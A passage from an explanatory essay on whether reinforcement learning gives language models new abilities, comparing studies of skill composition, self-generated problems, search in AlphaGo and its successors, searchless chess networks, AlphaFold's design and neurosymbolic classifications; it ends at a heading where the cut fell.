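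The programming results are a better defence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the curves for code crossed in much the same way. Guessing probably exaggerates the base model's lead in mathematics but cannot explain the whole pattern.

### New skills from old ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from experiments on combining skills. To see why combining skills matters, suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time. It will complete a 40-step problem about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. But it will complete a five-step problem 3% of the time, and a group of sixteen attempts will contain at least one success about 40% of the time. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the 40-step problem 13% of the time.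 Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but the model can now solve in a few tries a problem it previously had almost no chance of solving.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in the training. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data with next-token prediction produced none of these abilities.

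*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) shows the process in more detail. The researchers built an artificial language in which they could check every step. Its rules replace short strings with single letters, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They pretrained a small network on chains of single steps, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. The reward checked only the format and the final letter. The ordinary solutions to the hardest problems exceeded the token limit, so the network needed shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

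The model had learned to merge steps, going straight from "bae" to "a" instead of first turning "bae" into "bc". These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and the model then reused them on new problems. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful answers, worked faster at first and then levelled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

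Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it would almost never have produced before training. But the token limit makes the result look more dramatic, because the hardest problems needed a shorter way to reach the answer rather than an unfamiliar kind of step.

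Other experiments found much less. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with renamed numbers, either by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, a model taught only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and one taught only the backward method at about 50%. A model taught both learned which to use and scored at least 95%. None of the models developed a method it had not been taught. Training lasted 500 to 1,000 steps and may have stopped too early, although steps in such different experiments are not directly comparable.

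*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. This is easier to square with Yuan and colleagues' result than it looks, since their model had practised combining functions, while the OMEGA models had practised each skill alone. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this reading in larger models. Its researchers joined pairs of maths problems so that the second depended on the first, trained on those pairs, and then tested the models on chains of three:

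| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These are average scores, not high-k scores, so they show that the skill improves and spreads to longer chains, but not that the base models could never do it. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the high-k comparison for models that use tools. It finds that RL expands what the models can do on tasks that require several linked searches, mostly because the trained models reason better about what they retrieve.

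Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning raises pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining covered thinly, and only when the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. School and competition mathematics is common on the web, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw so little expansion on those problems.

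Combining known steps falls short of the skill discovery described earlier, but every formal proof in mathematics is a chain of simple, known steps. A model that could keep combining them reliably, and store useful combinations as new steps, would have no fixed limit on which theorems it could prove. However, the number of possible chains grows enormously with their length, so the model must get better at choosing among them as well as at carrying them out.

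### Problems with no successful attempts

Developers can get a learning signal from problems that a model never solves, for example by giving partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so solutions could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards produced no improvement.

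The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. If one failed program passes three tests out of ten and another passes six, their rewards differ, so the model can learn from the comparison. This phase soon stalled with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but that was enough for all-or-nothing rewards to start working. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

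The result is hard to explain as a simple reweighting of answers the model already gave. But people wrote the tests and chose the intermediate reward, so they helped guide the model to the solution. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models did well on harder versions and some combinations of known skills, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

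A teacher can also supply the missing successes. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then went back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from the teacher, as they do in distillation, and the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

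### Training without human problems

Reinforcement learning normally needs a supply of problems, and people wrote most of them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this requirement by having one language model both set the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and it takes one of three forms:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
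- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them. If the program works, is safe and gives the same result each time, the system stores the problem with its output. The model then tries to solve stored problems, and the interpreter checks its answers. The model gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder ones. This keeps the problems in the range of difficulty where GRPO-style training can improve the model.

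The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers to the training problems, not the model's knowledge. The method starts from a pretrained model that has already learned Python, and ideas about what makes a problem interesting, from code people wrote. People also designed the interpreter and chose the three forms. Without pretraining, the loop could hardly begin, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token programs and almost none of them run. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, nearly all of them legal, which is a large part of why systems can learn board games from scratch.

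Such a system starts from what it learned from human text, but the interpreter checks its answers without relying on human opinion. As before, moving far from that starting point depends on whether practice on problems the model can sometimes solve brings harder ones within reach, and on whether the model keeps proposing problems that require something new. It could instead keep generating variations on what it already does well. Extending the method to subjects where no program can run the answer is harder still. If a majority vote among the model's own answers replaces the interpreter, training will reinforce any mistake that most of its attempts share.

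### A decisive experiment

The largest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 8 billion. The longest runs on real language models lasted a few thousand steps. Frontier models are much larger and their developers train them on far more problems, so the losses that Yue and colleagues found and the gains in small artificial tasks may not carry over to them. A larger base model might start with so many partial skills that combining them takes it much further. Or it might already solve so many problems within a thousand attempts that reinforcement learning adds little.

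To settle the question, researchers would need a large model whose pretraining data they could search. They would choose a method, such as a particular proof technique, and remove every description and use of it from the data. They would then collect problems that require the method and let the base model try them a very large number of times, because zero successes in n attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand failures, the rate could still be one in 350, which ordinary training could easily pick up. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million failed attempts.

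The researchers would next train the model with reinforcement learning on other problems, without a teacher or hints, and then retest it on the first set. If it solved those problems within a few attempts, and a proof checker accepted every step, it would have gained an ability that it did not have in practice after pretraining. If long training with hundreds of attempts per problem never produced this result across several methods and model sizes, Yue and colleagues' conclusion would hold well beyond the small models they tested.

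This experiment would still be needed even if a model solved a famous open problem. The solution would show that the finished model had done something no person had, but not whether the ability came from reinforcement learning. To establish that, the developer would also have to publish how often the base model finds the same solution.

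## What search contributes in AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo and its successors play far better than any human. Critics of training on human data cite them because the later versions learned entirely from self-play, while advocates of hybrid systems cite them because every version searches through possible moves before it plays. DeepMind tested some of the parts separately, so we can estimate roughly how much each contributed.

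### The parts of AlphaGo

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so an exhaustive search would examine about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to reduce this number in two ways. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on the promising ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end.

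DeepMind built the system in four stages:

1. Imitation: a policy network learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. This is much like pretraining, with moves instead of tokens.
2. Self-play: a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves of the winning side more likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games, with neither using search.
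3. Evaluation: the improved network played millions of games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each. When DeepMind had instead used many positions from each human game, the value network had simply memorised the results.
4. Search: during a game, a method called Monte Carlo tree search uses the networks to explore possible continuations.

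AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How the search chooses a move

Each simulation in Monte Carlo tree search follows one line of play from the current position, choosing the most promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The networks evaluate that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move that led there. The original AlphaGo also played each line out to the end of the game with a fast, crude policy and weighted the result equally with the value network's estimate.

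At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, where 1 means a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher P and shrinks as the search visits them.

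Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.09 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.09 | 0.64 |

The policy network gives A a much higher probability, but B has led to better positions, so the next simulation tries B. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so a few lucky evaluations are less likely to decide its choice. If the search stopped now, AlphaGo would still play A. But a longer search would lead it to play B, if the Q values stay the same and no other move gets any visits. B would overtake A after about 90 more simulations, and after 1,600 in total, B would have roughly 1,290 visits and A 310.

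Silver and colleagues found that the original imitation network guided the search better than the self-play network, even though the imitation network was the weaker player. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated the self-play network on a single best move. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in language models after reinforcement learning. For evaluating positions, however, a value network based on the self-play network's games worked better than one based on the imitation network's games.

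### AlphaGo Zero's moving target

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It had a single network, initialized with random parameters, that produced both move probabilities and an evaluation of the position. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations for every move, and the network then trained on the results of those searches.

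In the example above, the network gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, but after 1,600 simulations the search had given 19% of its visits to A and 81% to B. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's percentages. The next search starts from better probabilities and can find better moves still, which become the next target. Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, the penalty for each position is

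(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of z, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The second part is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, except that the targets come from the search instead of human writers. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore still learns by imitation. It can keep improving because it imitates its own play with search, which is stronger than its play without search and improves whenever the network does.

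This works only if the search tries the good moves. A move with a probability of one in a billion gets almost no bonus, so the search would almost never try it. To avoid this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the move probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%. If a tenth of the noise falls on the unlikely move, its probability P rises to 0.025. The search will then probably try the move, and can drop it if it looks bad. A language model that samples whole answers from its own distribution has no equally simple way to try answers to which it assigns almost no probability.

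AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and later favored some that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

### What the ratings show

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move, which included AlphaGo Zero's network playing without any search:

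| Player | Human games in training | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, full system | No | Yes | 5,185 |

Removing search lowered AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. That difference implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, although Elo ratings are unreliable over such large gaps. The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search, because training had taught it much of what earlier searches had found.

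AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training, but it is hard to tell how much avoiding human games helped, because its network also had a much better design. In tests that trained different designs on the same games, switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Together, these gains come close to the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

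AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points higher and won their match 89–11, though some of that lead may come from differences other than the human games. Master had also beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human data did not keep it at the human level. This counts against Sutton's claim that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, although Master did end up weaker than AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games.

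A system that only imitated people played much worse than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play. The researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training and a larger version predicted 51.3% after forty. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day. It also seems to have judged positions better, since its mean squared error in predicting the winners of professional games was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although the paper's main text states the opposite. Predicting experts' moves and playing well are different skills in Go, much as predicting text and answering questions are for language models.

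The comparison understates the value of human data a little, since the human-trained network learned from amateur games. A network trained on professional games would probably have played better, but far fewer of those games exist.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, given only the rules of each game. AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and reflected copies of each Go position, which are equivalent under the rules. AlphaZero dropped this shortcut because it does not work in chess, and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

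In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A network that evaluates positions well can evidently replace a great deal of search, but AlphaZero still examined far more positions than any person considers.

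MuZero removed the rules from the search as well. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learned a model that predicts the consequences of each move, then searched through those predictions. It remained superhuman at all three board games and set records on Atari video games, where the program is not given a list of rules. However, it learned its model from games in which the actual rules determined what happened and who won.

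DeepMind removed human games, game-specific shortcuts and finally the built-in simulator, but kept the search in each of these systems. The MuZero paper notes that learning methods that don't use a model to plan were far behind in chess and Go.

### Chess without search

The best-known attempt to do without search is *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". To create the training data, Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations. It plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

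A chess network that plays without search reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The result shows that a network can learn to approximate the conclusions of a search and reach them in one step.

Its rating against other programs on Lichess, however, was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from the two groups of players may not be comparable, that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also receives only the current position, so it cannot tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. To fix this,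 the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the player still used search in those positions.

They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. Its ratings show what search adds to the same networks:

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
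| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

With only 400 simulations per move, search added 440 to 690 Elo points. The 270-million-parameter transformer scored 2,299 in the same tournament, and its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, scored 2,711. That gap gives the transformer an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say that larger networks might or might not close the gap, and that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than the teacher. People supplied the positions in this experiment, but Stockfish evaluated them using search, so the result doesn't show a model surpassing humans by imitating them.

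*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) notes that all the recent searchless chess networks learned by imitating a stronger, slower teacher. It also objects to the word "grandmaster", because the evidence comes mostly from fast online games and no one has tested these networks in slow games, where people play best. The strongest such network, which learned from Leela's searches, solves 99.9% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move but only 58.0% of those with a checkmate in five. Without search, it is less reliable when the right move depends on a long, exact sequence.

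They then trained this network further by self-play, without search at any stage. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. It solved more puzzles, but mainly those where the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. It gained nothing on puzzles where that network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do. But the training lasted only 2,000 steps and started from a network that had already learned a great deal from search, so longer training might achieve more.

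"Without search" may also be slightly misleading, because a network can learn something like a short search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs that Leela's network represents later moves while choosing the next one, although no one programmed it to. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that the network's learned preferences can override this look-ahead in its final choice of move.

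Better networks have not made explicit search obsolete in chess, where Leela and Stockfish both still use it. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that is strong on its own and also improved the full Leela engine, which then won elite tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

### Human data or search?

In Go, search during play added about 2,130 Elo points, while training without human games added at most a few hundred. Master, which started from human data, came close to AlphaGo Zero's strength, so the lack of human data is unlikely to be the main reason AlphaGo Zero was so strong.

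But most of Master's training was also self-play, so this comparison is weak evidence of the value of learning from something other than people. The 2016 system provides a rough estimate. After self-play training, its network beat the imitation network in 80% of games without any search, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. The gains were much larger when later systems combined self-play with search, although those systems also had better networks and more training.

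The contributions of the network and search are also hard to separate because search corrects the network's first choice during play and provides the better moves that the network learns from during training. Much of the skill of even the 3,055-point network therefore comes from search. A fairer test would train the same network on the same amount of self-play with and without search, then compare the results with search turned off. None of these papers reports such a test at full scale.

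Silver and Sutton are right that a system can go far beyond people once it learns from results, and advocates of hybrids are right that AlphaGo and its successors needed search to do so. Neither finding implies that a system must avoid human data.

### Why language models cannot simply copy the recipe

Go has exact rules, so a program can accurately work out the position after any sequence of moves. A language model planning a business or a cancer treatment has to guess what each step would lead to, and a deeper search built on bad guesses can make the plan worse. MuZero shows that a system can learn a model good enough for search, but it did so in games it could play millions of times.

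Each Go game also ends with a clear winner. The scoring rules AlphaGo Zero used include half a point, which prevents draws, so even a game between two terrible players provides a lesson. A language model, by contrast, usually learns nothing from a problem it always fails. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises automatically. Search also suggests a better choice at every move, whereas a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which steps were good.

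Practice can also take far longer in a laboratory than in Go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A laboratory that ran a thousand day-long experiments at once would need more than 13 years to do as many.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a move in Go. If a move is a token, there are far more options than in Go, and most choices hardly matter. If it is a whole step of reasoning, the program cannot list all the options, and it needs a way to evaluate a half-finished argument. Models can try several approaches in their written working, but this has not made them strong chess players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) stated that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

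Formal mathematics is the field most similar to games like Go. A proof checker applies exact rules, determines clearly whether a proof is valid, and takes little compute, so AlphaProof could use much the same method. But theorems don't get harder as the learner improves, the way a self-play opponent does, so such a system still needs a supply of problems at the right level.

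## AlphaFold and the dispute over what counts as a hybrid

Advocates of hybrid systems often mention AlphaFold together with AlphaGo, but unlike AlphaGo, AlphaFold doesn't play against itself or search through moves. It learns from examples with known answers and relies almost entirely on a neural network. Whether it counts as a hybrid depends on how broadly one defines the word, as it does for a language model that can run code.

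### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. There are 20 common kinds, so a protein's sequence can be written as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. By 2021, researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins but knew the sequences of billions.

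In principle, a program could calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain that this has proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins, partly because the simulations need too much computing power. Other researchers looked for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, combines ideas from both approaches.

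### From sequence to structure

Before the network runs, conventional software searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. The software also looks for measured structures of related proteins, called templates, and passes a few to the network if it finds any.

The aligned sequences contain clues about which residues touch. Suppose the software finds 100 relatives, of which 60 have a large residue at position 20 and 40 have one at position 75. If the two positions varied independently, about 24 sequences (100 × 0.6 × 0.4) would have large residues at both. If none do, the two positions are probably next to each other in the folded protein, with room for only one large residue.

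The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks and works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for each pair of residues, which represents their relative positions. Each block uses patterns in the sequences to update the pair table, which then influences how the network processes the sequences.

The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 4 apart, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. Jumper and colleagues designed the Evoformer's triangle updates with this constraint in mind. To revise the entry z for residues i and j, the network goes through every third residue k and combines the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of these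 updates is

z_ij ← z_ij + W Σ_k a_ik b_jk

The network computes the lists of numbers a_ik and b_jk from the entries for the pairs (i, k) and (j, k), then multiplies them item by item. Training sets the weights W. The formula doesn't contain the rule about distances. It makes such rules easy to learn, but nothing forces the network's output to satisfy them.

The structure module then converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them. It doesn't enforce the bonds between neighbouring residues, so it can adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest.

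AlphaFold feeds its result back into the network and runs it again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To follow the process, they read out a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes. For one protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging pieces until almost the end. This is a search only in a loose sense, because AlphaFold has no separate program like AlphaGo's tree search to list and compare alternatives.

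Finally, a conventional physics program adjusts the atoms using Amber, a set of equations for the forces between them. This step, called relaxation, removes physically impossible details such as badly stretched bonds.

### Training, accuracy and ablations

AlphaFold 2 trained on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. Its main training penalty depends on the distances between predicted and measured atom positions. The network also has to fill in letters hidden in the related protein sequences, similar to how language models learn from text.

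Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measured structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate. It avoided the model collapse discussed earlier partly because the first network had used all the related sequences it could get, while the second was given only some of them and had to learn to reach the same structure from weaker evidence. The training data also still included measured structures.

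CASP, a contest held every two years, tests such systems on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst 5% of residues in each prediction. That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46.

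To find out which parts mattered, Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part and measured the effect. Either kind of triangle update was enough for high accuracy, but using both worked better. Recycling helped markedly. The final physical relaxation didn't improve accuracy.

The related sequences mattered a lot for some proteins. Removing one of two large sequence databases lowered the average score by less than a point on GDT, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how close residues are to their correct positions. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold seems to need about 30 related sequences to find a protein's rough shape, and more than 100 adds little.

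### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. Many of these have no amino acids, so a design based on residues became awkward. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, replaced the structure module. During training, software adds random noise to the measured positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the original positions. It learns details such as bond lengths when there is little noise, and the overall shape when there is a lot. To make a prediction, it starts with random positions and removes the noise step by step.

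This allowed them to drop much of the built-in geometry. AlphaFold 3 doesn't represent residues as rigid bodies, and its training includes no penalties for impossible bonds. AlphaFold 2's structure module guaranteed that rotating the whole protein would rotate the prediction with it. AlphaFold 3 has no such guarantee and learns from randomly rotated examples instead. Abramson and colleagues had already noticed they could remove most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module with only a modest effect on accuracy. They also simplified the Evoformer, but left how it processes the pair table largely unchanged.

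AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the last version of AlphaFold 2 on both single proteins and protein complexes. This fits Sutton's view that learning can replace hand-built knowledge, but so much else changed that we can't tell how much removing the built-in geometry helped.

It also caused some new mistakes. On a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong chirality, meaning that part of a molecule was a mirror image of the real one. The system sometimes placed atoms on top of each other, or predicted a compact shape for a region that has no fixed shape. To reduce this last error, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from the older system to the training data. For the benchmark, they also had AlphaFold 3 produce 25 candidates for each target. They divided a candidate's score by 100 if its small molecule had a chirality error or overlapped with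 the protein. So they chose among the network's answers using rules similar to some of the geometric rules they had removed from it.

### Learning from measurements

AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about whether there is an imitation ceiling, because the structures it learned to predict come from experiments. Rothman (2023) notes in *Starting at Go* that it was built on decades of laboratory work. People chose which proteins to measure and interpreted the results, but the training data do not consist of experts' guesses about how a sequence would fold, so AlphaFold was not trained to repeat the mistakes in such guesses.

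AlphaFold is more like the hypothetical model that learns from Tycho Brahe's journal. Its success shows that a real system trained on recorded facts can surpass the people who recorded them, but it gives no evidence about whether a model can surpass the opinions and reasoning in human text.

Its training data do limit it in another way. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold generally predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which isn't always the shape a protein has in a living cell. For example, cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when certain molecules bind, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. It also hasn't surpassed people at every task, since it did worse on ten RNA structures from the next CASP contest than the best team that combined software with human expertise.

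### Kautz's six types

A symbolic solution to protein folding would calculate a protein's shape from the laws of physics. AlphaFold uses explicit physics only in the last step, where the physics does not improve accuracy. Belle and Marcus point instead to the geometric constraints in AlphaFold's design and call it "very much in the spirit of" neurosymbolic modelling, which is a more cautious claim than calling it a neurosymbolic system.

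The best-known attempt to sort such systems comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented six types in a lecture in February 2020. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes them as a scale that runs from the least to the most mature integration:

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A language model |
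| 2 | A symbolic program uses a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program each do part of the job | A network lists the objects in a picture, and a program answers questions about them |
| 4 | Training builds symbolic knowledge into the network's weights | A network trained on solved equations |
| 5 | The training penalty includes logical rules | Logic Tensor Networks |
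| 6 | The network itself carries out symbolic reasoning | None, according to Kautz |

Types 4 and 5 are easy to confuse, and Kautz originally put them under one heading, according to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022). Type 1, which is standard deep learning, is more controversial. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), a survey by Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, acknowledges that some people would call it a stretch to count Type 1 as neurosymbolic.

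AlphaFold seems to belong mostly to type 1. *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2020) assigns networks that work on graphs to that type. The Evoformer treats a protein as a graph, with residues as points and links between those that are close together. Late in training, AlphaFold 2 was also penalized for violating chemical constraints. This resembles type 5, although the constraints concern geometry rather than logic.

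A language model that runs code is harder to classify. Kautz writes type 2 as Symbolic[Neuro] and type 6 as Neuro[Symbolic]. If the brackets mean "uses as a subroutine", a model that calls a Python interpreter belongs to type 6, supposedly the most advanced. But d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe type 6 as true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, and the interpreter is outside the network. Kautz's research page at the University of Virginia, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the field broadly, as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

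### Integration and hybrid systems

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a later article with the same main title, d'Avila Garcez (2025) draws a simpler distinction between neurosymbolic integration and neurosymbolic hybrid systems. Integration puts logic into the network, for example by shaping its architecture or training penalty so that it learns to follow a rule. A hybrid keeps the neural and symbolic parts separate, as when a proof assistant checks what a language model writes.

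D'Avila Garcez is most interested in integration. He wants developers to repeatedly extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about those rules with logic, and train the results back into a smaller network. For example, a network might learn from pictures of block towers that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Once software has extracted this rule, developers can apply it to towers of any height and reuse it to compare numbers. He admits that extracting knowledge from a network as large as a language model may be impossible.

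D'Avila Garcez also says a network isn't neurosymbolic just because somebody wrote it in Python or because its inputs and outputs are symbols. The second exclusion rules out Kautz's type 1. However, he does count a language model as part of a neurosymbolic system when it writes programs that the system then runs. He calls AlphaFold arguably the greatest achievement of AI to date, but describes it as a narrow system and never as a neurosymbolic one.

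### Marcus on Claude Code

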